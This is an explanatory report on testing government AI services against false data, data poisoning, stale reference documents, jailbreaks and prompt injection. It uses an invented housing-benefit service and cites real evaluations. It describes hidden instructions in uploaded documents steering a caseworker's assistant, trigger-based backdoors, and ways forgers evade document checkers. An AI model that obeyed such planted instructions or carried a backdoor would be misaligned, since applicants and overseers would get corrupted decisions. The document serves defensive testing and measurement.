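# Measuring how government AI systems fail under false data, data poisoning and jailbreaking

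## Government AI systems and the ways they can be corrupted

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer questions, check documents, choose which cases to review more closely and help staff with paperwork. Like any software, these systems make mistakes without outside interference. They also fail because someone gives them false information, tampers with the data they learn from or the documents they retrieve, or writes prompts that get them to break their rules. Researchers who study such failures want to know how often they happen, how much harm they do and how quickly anyone notices. They use methods from computer security, statistics and public administration.

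A hypothetical housing-support service receives 200,000 applications a year. It has a public chatbot, a program that checks the payslips and tenancy agreements people upload, a tool that scores each application for fraud risk, and an assistant that summarises files for caseworkers. Real governments use systems similar to all four.

### The systems and how widely governments use them

Chatbots are the most visible kind of government AI system. The US government launched one, America.gov, in September 2026. According to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026), it draws on more than 29,000 official sources, answers questions about benefits, fees and eligibility, and lets people upload a government PDF and ask about it. For now it only gives information. Lotz (2026) reports in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that a version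 due in early 2027 will let people complete forms and applications.

Document and identity checks take a file or photograph and return a verdict, such as genuine or suspect. The US Administration for Children and Families has two tools that flag grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders on diversity programmes, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Those tools look for breaches of policy, while the invented housing service's checker looks for forgery, but in both cases the person reviewing a flagged file is already suspicious of it when they open it.

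Risk scores rank cases so that staff know which to open first. The FBI has a machine-learning system that triages threats this way at its field offices. It appears in the federal inventory of AI uses, which the think tank Brookings analysed in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

AI assistants for staff have spread fastest through ordinary office software. FedScoop reports that, according to an official at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, more than three quarters of the largest federal agencies gave at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini in 2025. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, offers agencies a platform called USAi for chat, code generation and document summaries. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an Ernst &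 Young survey that found 64% of federal employees use AI daily or several times a week.

Agents carry out transactions themselves, so an agent's error can put a wrong record on file or send money to the wrong place, whereas a chatbot's error misinforms someone. Ukraine's public-services app, Diia, added an agent on 14 May 2026. The agent issues residence records and takes payment of traffic fines, and the responsible ministry says 3 million people used it in the first month, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month*.

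Counts of government AI uses need careful reading. Brookings finds more than 3,600 uses at 41 US agencies in 2025, up 69% in a year. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the growth at 105% because it uses a lower 2024 count, 1,757, than the figure of a little over 2,100 implied by the Brookings percentage. NASA alone went from 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed its reporting but had not greatly changed its use of AI. Without NASA, the Brookings growth rate is about 50%. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 listed uses were in operation or in pilots.

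The inventory also leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) excuses agencies from listing common commercial products individually unless the use is high-impact, so a chatbot that tens of thousands of officials use every day may not have its own entry. Less data is available outside the US. OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* analysed 200 government uses of AI from various countries and found that 57% served to automate, streamline or tailor processes and services.

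### How a model learns, and how it looks things up

A model is a large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. To train a fraud-risk score, developers gather past applications with known outcomes, run each through the model, compare its estimate with the known outcome, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this many thousands of times. Developers first train the language models behind chatbots to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, much of it from the public web. They then fine-tune the models, which means training them further on examples of good answers and on ratings of the models' own answers.

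When training ends, only the model's numbers remain, and nobody can tell which ones came from a particular web page or application. Banerjee and Aarne stress that poisoned examples can bias a model without leaving an obvious trace in the finished system, whereas security tools can flag a change to ordinary program code.

Data from a system's operation also flows back into its training. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, divides an AI system into a training environment and an operation environment, and assumes that developers keep fine-tuning the model on data from operation. In the invented housing service, suppose a forged payslip gets past the checker and a caseworker approves the claim. The archive now holds that file as an honest case, and the next version of the fraud score will be trained on it.

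Retraining is a slow way to tell a chatbot that a benefit rate changed on Monday. Many services therefore use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a design in which a language model answers from documents fetched for each question. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, works this way. It opened quietly to users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026, as Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) recounts, and the full launch followed in May. The same agency explains the engineering in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026):

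1. Before anyone asks a question, the system filters GOV.UK's pages, favouring authoritative and current guidance and dropping anything with personal information. It then cuts each page into sections that follow the page's headings.
2. An embedding model turns each section into a list of numbers, such that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. When a question comes in, a guardrail (a separate filter) blocks inappropriate ones. A router works out what the person wants: a greeting returned, advice the service cannot give, or an answer from published guidance.
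4. The system looks for the sections whose numbers lie closest to those of the question, and re-ranks them to favour current and relevant types of document.
5. A language model made by the company Anthropic receives the question and the chosen sections, with instructions to answer only from GOV.UK guidance and to cite it.
6. A second guardrail checks the answer before it goes out.

Outside material enters through the pages and the question, and on a service like America.gov, also through the uploaded file. The language model's training data also affects its answers, and filtering at the first step cannot remove that influence.

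The Government Digital Service scores such a system's answers on whether they stick to the retrieved text and whether their facts agree with GOV.UK. Both criteria are sensible, but an answer copied faithfully from an out-of-date GOV.UK page would pass both.

### Five kinds of corruption

The ways of corrupting a government AI system are easier to understand when grouped by who supplies the bad material and when it reaches the system. All the examples in the table come from the invented housing service.

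| Kind | Meaning | Who supplies it | Stage | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False data | Untrue information given to a system in use, by deceit or honest error | An applicant, or someone vouching for one | Input | A forged payslip, or an income typed with a digit missing |
| Data poisoning | Planting data in a model's training material to change what it learns | Anyone who can write to that material: web authors, dataset contributors, insiders | Training | Staged applications that teach the fraud score to trust a certain employer |
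| Reference corruption | False or outdated content in the documents a system looks up | An intruder, a careless editor, or nobody, when a page simply goes stale | Retrieval | Last year's income limit, still on the guidance page |
| Jailbreak | A prompt by which a user gets a model to break rules it normally keeps | The user | Conversation | A user coaxes the chatbot into explaining how to hide savings |
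| Prompt injection | Instructions placed in material the model reads, so that it obeys someone other than its operator | A third party or an applicant | Reading | Hidden text in a tenancy agreement that tells the caseworker's assistant to recommend approval |

A single document can fall into two categories. If a tenancy agreement overstates the rent and also contains a hidden instruction, the rent is false data and the instruction is prompt injection. A tester has to check separately whether the system accepted the false rent and whether it followed the instruction. Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection in that the user deliberately tries to make the system break its rules, whereas the caseworker who opens the doctored agreement does not know it contains an instruction.

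The forged payslip that ended up in the archive is harder to classify. It corrupts the next fraud score much as poisoning would, but the forger wanted a housing payment and was not trying to alter the model. By the definition above, it is still false data, even though its effects are long-lasting. A service that guards only against deliberate poisoning will miss it.

Papers define these attacks differently, which limits how far their results can be compared. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) counts the manipulation of knowledge repositories as data poisoning, alongside tampering with training sets and ready-made models. Kiribuchi and colleagues map their categories onto MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, and this mapping places both jailbreaks and the poisoning of RAG documents under prompt injection. A success rate for "prompt injection" in one paper may therefore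 cover attacks that another paper classifies differently. The narrower terms are more useful to testers because the repairs differ. An editor can correct a bad guidance page in minutes, but a poisoned model may need retraining, and its owner may never find out which examples corrupted it.

### Accurate and brittle at once

Brittleness is a large loss of performance from a small or ordinary change in the input. It can hide behind an excellent accuracy figure, and simple arithmetic shows how. Overall accuracy is an average over the conditions a system meets, weighted by how common each is:

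overall accuracy = (1 − p) × accuracy in ordinary conditions + p × accuracy in the odd condition

where p is the share of cases in the odd condition. Say the invented service's document checker is right about 98% of flat scans but only 40% of photographs taken at an angle, and that 2% of applicants send such photographs. Its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 98% + 0.02 × 40%, or about 96.8%. Few managers would worry about a drop of just over one point. Yet 2% of 200,000 applications is 4,000, and the checker gets 2,400 of them wrong.

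The 96.8% figure applies to honest applicants, not to forgers, who can choose how they photograph their documents. Once forgers learn that angled photographs confuse the checker, they will all submit their documents that way, and the service can't use the 96.8% figure to predict how well it will cope.

The extreme case is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present. If no test case contains the trigger, p is zero and the model can score full marks. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two triggers at once. One of them is a string, such as the name of a government body, that the developer's own tests would be unlikely to include.

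America.gov was a mild public example of instability in its first days. Lotz and colleagues at the news site Axios asked it who had won the 2020 presidential election. On the morning of 30 September, some of them got a refusal while others, elsewhere in the country, got the correct answer. Reframing the question sometimes changed the response. These results suggest brittleness but don't establish it. A former federal technology official told Lotz that the model might be answering or refusing a borderline question by chance, that Gemini and Grok, the two models behind the site, might treat the question differently, or that some users were seeing stored answers. To separate the effects of chance and wording, a tester would have to ask each version of the question many times under fixed conditions.

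Resilience is how well the whole service keeps working under attack, notices failure and recovers. A service with a brittle checker can still be fairly resilient if caseworkers look at a random sample of the checker's verdicts and applicants can reach a person. When GOV.UK Chat launched, the government's announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), said that helplines would remain available to those who need them. Conversely, a robust model does little good in a service where nobody would notice it failing.

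### What sets government apart

The following conditions are unusual in combination, and each one changes what a test has to measure. None is unique to government, since banks and insurers also face forged documents and regulated decisions.

People who rely on a government service often cannot switch to another provider. A shopper who gets nonsense from a retailer's chatbot can try another shop, and the retailer sees the lost sale. An applicant for housing support has only one office to deal with, so the service can fail a group of people for months without any drop in demand. The agency therefore has to look for these failures itself.

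Applicants also have money or legal status at stake, so some have a reason to deceive the system, and a wrongful refusal would seriously harm the rest. A checker that catches every forgery but also rejects a tenth of honest payslips should therefore fail its test.

Government decisions must be lawful and open to appeal, so someone must be able to reconstruct how they were made. Brookings notes that with older software, an administrator can trace a surprising database result step by step, but when an AI system suggests denying a benefit, the reasoning may be hard to explain or even reproduce. US rules require testing, monitoring and appeal information for "high-impact" uses. Agencies reported 445 such uses in 2025, and more than 85% of those in deployment lacked some of the required information on managing risk.

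The high-impact label is narrow. It applies when AI is the "principal basis" for a decision, and agencies judged that 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to know whether AI is the principal basis, since these systems usually inform a human. The invented service's fraud score is an example of this difficulty. It only sets the order of the queue, so an agency could argue that it falls outside the rule. But that order determines which families get investigated, so a tester should treat the score as high-impact.

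Finally, the model usually comes from a company. Brookings found that contractors were involved in developing 72% of the deployed systems for which agencies reported how the work was done. Anthropic supplies GOV.UK Chat's models, and GSA has negotiated a discount on ChatGPT for US agencies. Hershkovitz sees a basic weakness in this reliance on data and models that governments do not fully control. An agency can seldom inspect the training data, so it has to infer poisoning from the model's behaviour. If the supplier updates the model, the agency's earlier test results are for a version it no longer uses.

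### From demonstrations to a science

The America.gov episode showed that a failure is possible, but it does not show how often the site gives a wrong or inconsistent answer. Outsiders also could not repeat it properly, because they did not know the site's instructions or guardrails. A repeatable test records the model version, the operator's instructions, the state of the reference documents, the exact inputs and the number of attempts, so that a second team can run it and get a similar result.

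Test results also have to be comparable across systems, and a single number is rarely enough to compare them. Suppose one chatbot gives acceptable answers 95% of the time in normal use and 80% under attack, while another manages 70% and 65%. The resilience gap, which is the share of acceptable responses at baseline minus the share under attack, is 15 points for the first chatbot and 5 for the second. Publishing only the gap would steer buyers to the second, which serves the public worse in both conditions. Shared benchmarks would help, but few suitable ones exist for public services.

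The hardest requirement is to check predictions against what happens in use. Before launch, the invented housing service might predict that its checker will pass between 3% and 6% of forged payslips. A year later, auditors could take a random sample of submitted payslips, confirm each with the employer, and calculate what share of the forgeries the checker had passed. If it passed 20%, either the laboratory forgeries were too easy to detect or the forgers have adapted, and testers can use either finding to improve the next test.

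The OECD found that most governments lack the processes to measure AI's results and potential harms comprehensively, according to Global Government Forum's *OECD urges governments to take ‘high-benefit, low-risk’ approach to AI*. In FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*, Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said it was extremely difficult to tell from the US Justice Department's AI inventory how good the systems are or who is stress-testing them.

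## Deciding what to test and what counts as failure

Before attacking a service, a test team has to decide what the service includes, who might interfere with it and why, which outcomes count as failures, and what normal performance looks like. Two teams that decide these things differently can test the same chatbot and report very different failure rates, even if neither makes a mistake.

### Boundary, inputs and attackers

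A team could define the invented housing-support service as its four pieces of software, or as everything that happens between a person's first question and the office's payment, refusal or appeal hearing. The wider definition includes the caseworker who reads the assistant's summary, the staff who edit the guidance pages and the letter that tells the applicant the result.

Past failures are a reason to prefer the wider boundary. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) cites research on the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal and on MIDAS, Michigan's automated system for unemployment claims. Scholars often attribute such failures to too much attention to the decision itself and too little to the steps before and after it.

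The team lists every input inside the boundary and everyone who can write to each one. Typed questions and uploaded payslips are obvious inputs. The team is more likely to overlook the guidance pages that the chatbot retrieves, the notes that caseworkers add to a file, the supplier's model updates, and the archive that trains the next fraud score. Every applicant adds a case to that archive.

The team then asks what each of these people might want. An applicant may want a payment, and a landlord may want the rent that the payment covers. An organised group may file dozens of small claims to learn what gets through. Someone else may want the new address of a former partner who has fled. The list should also include honest mistakes, since a mistyped income enters through the same form field as a false one.

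### Failure and baseline

Most jailbreak studies count a model as safe if it refuses harmful requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that researchers increasingly question whether refusal is the same as safety. Refusal is a poor measure for a public service, because a chatbot that refused every question would get a perfect safety score without helping anyone. The housing service needs its own definition of failure, which could include wrong refusals, false official statements and leaks of personal data.

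Each definition should be precise enough that two strangers would classify responses the same way. For example, the team could call a statement false if someone who acted on it would miss a deadline, claim the wrong amount or not apply. Suppose the chatbot quotes last year's income limit and adds that the user should check with the office. Under that rule the answer probably fails, but a reasonable person could argue that the warning makes it acceptable. The team should settle such cases before it sees any results, while nobody knows which ruling would make the system look better. Governments have an advantage because law and published guidance determine many of the right answers, so a benefits lawyer can resolve most disputes.

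Evaluators should count different kinds of failure separately. If a test produces 40 wrong refusals and one leaked address, a combined figure of 41 failures hides the leak, which could get somebody killed.

The baseline is the system's performance on the same tasks without attack or corruption. If testers photograph forged payslips at an angle but scan honest ones flat, part of the difference in results would come from the camera angle, because the invented checker already reads angled photographs poorly. The honest payslips need the same angles and lighting as the forged ones. An agency may also want to know how well caseworkers did before they had any AI. That figure helps it decide whether to keep the system, but it can't replace the baseline.

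Applied to the invented service, these decisions produce a plan like this:

| Component | Input | Possible attacker | Failure | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Users' questions; guidance pages | A user who wants help with cheating; someone who can edit the guidance | Explains how to hide savings; states a wrong income limit; refuses a proper question | Share of improper requests it fulfils; share of ordinary questions it answers wrongly or refuses |
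| Document checker | Uploaded payslips and tenancy agreements | An applicant or landlord with a forged document | Passes a forgery; rejects an honest document | Share of forgeries passed; share of honest documents rejected |
| Fraud-risk score | Application details; the checker's verdict; past cases, through training | A group that files staged applications | Ranks the group's later claims as low risk; ranks honest families as high risk | Share of fraudulent claims ranked low; share of honest applicants ranked high, by group |
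| Caseworker's assistant | The whole case file | An applicant who hides an instruction in a document | Recommends approval because of the instruction; reveals another applicant's details | Share of doctored files that change the recommendation; number of leaks |

Every component has at least two measures because a developer can easily improve one at the expense of the other, and a report that gave only the improved measure would hide the harm. Suppose that each of the 200,000 applications includes one payslip and that 1% of the payslips are forged. A checker that passes 5% of forgeries lets 100 through. If it rejects 3% of genuine payslips, it wrongly rejects 5,940 people.

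### When two attack success rates are comparable

An agency choosing between two suppliers will want to compare their attack success rates. Chouldechova and five colleagues at Microsoft argue that such comparisons often don't support the conclusions that people draw from them. They propose that testers first write down a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

M = (s, D, C)

Here *s* is the success criterion, a rule that takes a request and the system's response and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it didn't. *D* is the distribution of attack goals, meaning what attackers ask for and how often. *C* stands for the conditions, such as how many attempts attackers get, what they know and whether they can practise on the target system itself.

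These parts, together with a rule for combining repeated attempts, define what Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability, α. In the simplest case, with one attempt per goal, α is the probability that *s* returns 1 for a goal drawn at random from *D* under conditions *C*. Testers can't observe α directly, so they estimate it by reporting an attack success rate, using a finite list of prompts to represent *D* and a human or machine judge to stand in for *s*.

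A comparison of two rates is sound if it has conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that it makes sense to compare the two values of α, the quantities the rates are meant to estimate. Measurement validity means that each reported rate is a good estimate of its own α. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate conceptual coherence with a medical trial. If doctors compared two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one, the new drug might look better just because its patients had less time to die, no matter how many patients enrolled.

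The invented document checker shows how much the distribution of goals matters. Suppose it passes 2% of crude forgeries and 30% of professional ones. One laboratory tests it with nine crude forgeries for every professional one and reports an attack success rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%, or 4.8%. Another uses equal numbers of each and reports 16%. Both calculations are correct, and the figures differ only because the laboratories used different mixes of forgeries. If competing suppliers reported figures based on different mixes, the agency might buy the wrong product.

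Comparisons can be just as misleading when the test conditions differ. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison that allowed one jailbreak method 392 tries at each request and the other method one. Success criteria can also differ. For example, one team may count the answer that gave an outdated income limit with a warning as a failure, while another team accepts it.

Two rates can still mislead even when the stated threat models match, because the prompts may not represent the goals they are meant to. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined 160 prompts that other researchers had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of these prompts "succeeded" without a jailbreak. This made the models look unsafe, but many of the prompts were harmless. One was a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the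 ten prompts about political activities, they judged that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, complying with seven would be borderline and complying with two would be clearly acceptable.

Someone testing the housing chatbot could easily make the same mistake. The chatbot's job includes answering questions about how savings affect eligibility, even though such a question may look like the start of a fraud. Testers can catch many such errors by making each request plainly and reading the answer before they try any attack. A judge who errs more often on one system's answers than on another's can also make the systems appear to differ when they don't.

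To compare two chatbots, the team changes the chatbot and holds everything else fixed. Comparisons between agencies are harder because rules such as income limits differ from city to city. The agencies' threat models don't have to be identical, but the agencies could agree on a general criterion for failure, such as "contradicts the agency's own current guidance", and apply it to similar mixes of questions.

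Nobody knows the true distribution of attackers' goals, least of all next year's, so any single overall rate depends on a guess. Testers should therefore publish the rate for each type of attack as well as the total. Another agency can then apply its own estimate of the mix to the 2% and 30% figures. Testers should also record every attempt individually. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often define their success rates ambiguously, and they had to run new experiments because the existing records weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

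None of this applies to a test whose only purpose is to find a fault. If a red team gets the chatbot to reveal one applicant's address, the agency should fix the fault and doesn't need a failure rate to justify the repair.

### What existing benchmarks offer

Building a test from nothing is expensive, so an agency will look for a ready-made benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a scoring method. Rystrøm and colleagues looked for benchmarks that would suit government use of AI agents. They derived their criteria from seven established theories about public administration, automation and the adoption of technology. A suitable benchmark, in their view, should:

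- be process-based, with separate tasks that depend on one another as they do in an office;
- be realistic, with tasks that people actually perform and data from the real world;
- be specific to the public sector, or to work under the same requirements;
- report cost and fairness alongside performance.

The researchers searched a preprint server and the proceedings of major machine-learning conferences for papers on benchmarks for agents. Their introduction gives the number analysed as 1,304, but their methods section counts 1,312 after removing duplicates. A language model classified the papers, writing a short analysis before answering yes, no or unknown for each criterion. To check the model, two people labelled each of 54 papers by hand, and the researchers revised their definitions over three rounds.

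No benchmark met all the criteria. Of the papers, 77.6% reported neither cost nor fairness, 1.9% reported fairness, and only one paper reported both. Eight benchmarks were both process-based and relevant to the public sector, but they covered areas such as courts, climate finance and logistics, which have little in common with deciding a claim for housing support.

Agreement between the model and the human labellers varied widely by criterion. Rystrøm and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 100% is perfect agreement and 0% is what chance would produce. Agreement was 100% on cost and 79.3% on public-sector relevance, but only 29.2% on whether a benchmark was process-based. The model accepted 27.3% of the checked papers as process-based, and the humans 8.8%. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that a lenient classifier makes their main finding safer, because it would tend to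 overcount suitable benchmarks. That holds for process and realism, but on public-sector relevance the model was stricter than the humans, accepting 15.2% against their 23.5%, so it may have missed some relevant benchmarks. Its instructions also excluded healthcare, which is a large part of government in many countries. Still, a missed benchmark would affect the main finding only if it also reported both cost and fairness, which almost none do. The main finding is therefore probably right, though the count of eight is less certain.

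The criteria don't include resistance to attack. Rystrøm and colleagues recognise that people can game a system whose decisions change with small alterations to the input, but they left robustness out because their early trials turned up too many different definitions of it. A benchmark could therefore satisfy every criterion without containing any forged documents or jailbreaks. The survey also didn't count attack tests for government systems, so it doesn't show how many exist.

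The criteria can still help someone design an attack test. A process-based test of the housing service would follow a forged payslip from upload to payment. A fair test would report whether the checker rejects genuine payslips more often when, for example, small employers write them by hand.

### Checking the plan for gaps

A team that lists threats from its own experience will miss some. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that can serve as a checklist. The latest finished edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

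They recognise three goals an attacker may have with any AI system: to stop others from using it (availability), to make it produce wrong results (integrity) or to extract confidential information (privacy). For generative systems, which produce text or images, they add a fourth goal, getting around the owner's restrictions (misuse). In the invented service, the chatbot and the assistant are generative, while the checker and the fraud score are predictive. Three goals for each of the four components, plus misuse for the two generative ones, make 14 combinations to consider.

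The plan in the table covers six of them: integrity for all four components, misuse for the chatbot and privacy for the assistant. The other eight need either a test or a written reason for leaving them out. The plan has nothing on availability, although Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that use specially designed inputs to consume computing time. A few such uploads on the last day before a deadline might stop honest applicants from filing. The plan also doesn't test whether someone could learn from the fraud score that a particular person had once applied. The team might reasonably leave that test out because the public never sees the scores, although staff do. The plan also omits misuse of the assistant, because it treats caseworkers only as people to protect.

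Attacker capabilities provide another check on the table. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues list control of the training data, control of the model, control of the resources the model reads, and the ability to send it queries. An attacker who controls the model could be the supplier or an intruder at the supplier, and the table includes neither.

The taxonomy also separates attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can only use the system as the public does, and a gray-box attacker is somewhere in between. A team that tests only black-box attacks assumes that no insider will help a fraudster.

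NIST's checklist also has gaps for a public service. Vassilev and colleagues exclude inaccuracy that arises without an attacker, which rules out the mistyped income and the outdated guidance page. They leave conventional attacks on the computers that host an AI system to other taxonomies. Their index has no separate entry for reference corruption or for an ordinary lie on a form. The closest entry is "evasion", in which someone alters an input so that the model misclassifies it.

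A draft of the next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), appeared on 9 November 2026 and is open for comment until 18 December. NIST (2026) says the draft concentrates on attacks on agents and adds an index of those attacks. It also replaces "AI" with "SI" ("super intelligence"), so anyone searching both editions will need both terms. The invented service currently has no agent. If the office let the assistant approve claims or issue payments, the team would need to go through the new index before launch.

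### Testing the model or the whole service

Testers can send prompts straight to the language model behind a chatbot, or they can test the complete service with its filters, documents and staff. Testing the model alone is cheaper and easier to repeat. In *AVISE*, Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) ran 25 jailbreak test cases against nine recent language models and found all nine vulnerable to some degree. They chose requests that would be harmful whatever the model's purpose, so that the same test would suit many systems. An agency could use results like these to narrow its choice of supplier, but not to find out whether a housing chatbot will misstate the income limit.

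A deployed chatbot also differs from the bare model. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the operator's instructions and the setting that controls randomness as part of the tested system's configuration. A success rate measured on the model with no instructions therefore applies to a different system from the one the public uses. Vassilev and colleagues write that building a model into an application can create new risks, such as exposing the application's own data. For example, a chatbot with access to applicants' records could leak an address that the bare model never received.

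The error can go in either direction, since safeguards around a model may stop attacks that would have succeeded against it. Only testing the safeguards and the model together can show their combined effect, because an estimate made by multiplying their separate failure rates can be badly wrong. Suppose that 20 of 100 jailbreaks work on the bare model and that a filter blocks 90 of the 100. Multiplying the two rates gives two successful attacks on the service, which is right only if the filter is equally good at stopping the attacks that work and the ones that don't. If the ten that get past the filter are all among the 20 that work, ten will succeed, and if none of them are, none will.

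Some failures come from how components interact. Suppose an honest applicant photographs a payslip at an angle and the checker marks it as suspect. The fraud score rises because it uses the checker's result as an input. The assistant then tells the caseworker that the document looks suspicious and that the applicant is high-risk. The caseworker treats these as two independent warnings, though both come from one bad photograph. Testing each tool separately would record one error by the checker and might find nothing wrong with the other two. The design of the surrounding system also affects how much harm a poisoned document does.

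Service testing has serious drawbacks. It needs a working copy of the service, invented applicants and caseworkers who would otherwise be deciding real claims. When a forged application gets through, the team may not know which component failed, and another agency with different rules may learn little from the result.

Whether to test the model or the whole service depends on the decision the agency faces. Model tests are useful for choosing a supplier and for quickly checking each update the supplier releases. The agency should base its decision to open a service to the public on a test of the whole service, because the failures that matter are the ones that reach applicants. If the service fails a case, the team can rerun that case on each component to find the cause.

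## Testing with false applications and forged documents

To measure how a service handles false information, testers submit information that differs from the truth by a known amount. They copy a case that the service handles correctly, change one thing in the copy and submit both versions. Because the cases are otherwise identical, a consistent difference in the results must come from the change. The method works for document checkers, identity checks and risk scores, and it does not require access to the model's internals.

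### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a team testing the invented housing service builds 500 realistic applications from people who earn £2,000 a month. It lowers the stated income in steps, edits the payslips to match and counts how many claims the service flags. Each £1 of hidden income adds 30p to the monthly payment, and the office pays nothing on a flagged claim. The results, also invented, might look like this:

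| Monthly income hidden | Claims flagged | Overpayment if unflagged | Average overpayment over all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 2% | £0 | £0 |
| £100 | 3% | £30 | £29 |
| £200 | 8% | £60 | £55 |
| £400 | 35% | £120 | £78 |
| £800 | 90% | £240 | £24 |

The loss peaks near £400 and then drops, because the service catches most of the biggest lies. A team that tested only the £800 lie would report a 90% catch rate and miss the lie that costs the most. The top row also matters because it gives the share of truthful claims that the service flags.

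The same approach can show how ordinary conditions affect honest people. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial liveness checkers, which judge whether a selfie shows a live person or a fake such as a printed photo or a mask. In the test, 634 paid volunteers took selfies on three models of phone. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users, and the researchers' benchmark was to reject fewer than 3% on the worst of the three phones.

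Seven of the nine systems met the benchmark in office lighting, but only one did in near darkness. One system rejected no one in office light, but in the dark it rejected 66% of the volunteers' iPhone selfies and 4% of their Samsung ones. A test on a single phone could have made that system look acceptable or useless, depending on the phone.

Howard and colleagues also had volunteers use an app that took the selfie automatically, without help from staff. Using a statistical model, they estimated typical rejection rates of 1.4% in office light, 2.8% with the app and 5.4% in the dark. Automation may not account for the whole increase with the app, because the colour and direction of the light also changed.

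Testing with documents is harder because real identity papers contain sensitive data that few agencies can share. *IDSPACE* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates artificial ones instead. The tester chooses what to vary, such as the holder's age, the type of fraud or the angle of the scan. The software then adjusts fonts, noise and sharpness until the artificial documents resemble a few real samples and fraud detectors give the same verdicts on both. The verdicts need to match because an artificial document that looks right to a person may still contain traces that change a detector's verdict.

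The generator forges documents by erasing a text field and writing a new value over it, or by pasting in a field cut from another document. Xie and colleagues report that, with as few as two real samples, it achieved 15–45% better agreement between verdicts on real and artificial documents than earlier methods did. They have published 359,240 artificial documents covering ten types of European ID. To adapt the method to payslips, an agency would still need some real payslips and detectors trained on them.

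Changing a single field can also make a checker look better than it is. If a tester lowers the gross pay on a payslip but leaves the tax alone, the checker may notice that the sums don't add up, but a careful forger would change both. After the single-field tests, the team should make forgeries in which the payslip, the bank statement and the form all agree. It should also print some of them and photograph them through the service's own app. As Xie and colleagues point out, such a photo has clean metadata (the file's hidden record of its origin) even though the document is false.

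### Honest mistakes and deliberate lies

An applicant who earns £2,000 but enters £200 may have made a typing error or may be lying. Errors and lies need separate tests because they follow different patterns and call for different responses.

Lies nearly always favour the applicant, but mistakes can help or harm them. Someone who overstates their income by typing £20,000 by mistake will probably be refused, and a score built to find understated income isn't designed to catch the error. The team can create realistic mistakes by copying the common types from caseworkers' logged corrections, such as a missing digit, a swapped day and month, or a year's pay entered as a month's.

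When a figure is probably a mistake, the service should ask the applicant to confirm it. If it sends the case to fraud investigators instead, the test should count a failure, even though the referral prevented an overpayment. The team should report money wrongly withheld separately from money wrongly paid. It should also report separate detection rates for mistakes and lies, because with a combined rate the service could raise its score by treating every typing error as fraud.

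### Government tests of documents and faces

Tests of document checkers use the same two measures as the housing service's test plan: the share of forgeries passed and the share of genuine documents rejected. *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026), from the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards, calls them the document false accept rate and the document false reject rate. It also groups forgeries into "species" by production method, so that testers can report a rate for each one.

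The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) measured both rates for seven commercial checkers in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. It used IDs from Maryland and California and fraudulent documents supplied through its investigators' laboratory. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, only one checker met the department's minimum thresholds for both rates. Five accepted too many forgeries, and four rejected too many genuine documents.

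One ID-checking system rejected 0.6% of genuine IDs but accepted 13.8% of forgeries. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine IDs and still accepted over 10% of forgeries, so it was more than three times as likely to accept a forgery as a genuine ID. Someone who saw only its false reject rate might have concluded that it was too strict but effective at stopping forgeries.

DHS gave the vendors code numbers, and those that did well have tended to name themselves. Microblink (2026) announced that its checker was the only one to meet every threshold. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* identifies the checker with the 0.6% rate as Incode's. An agency that already uses another company's product can't look up how that product did, so it should ask the vendor for its code number before renewing the contract.

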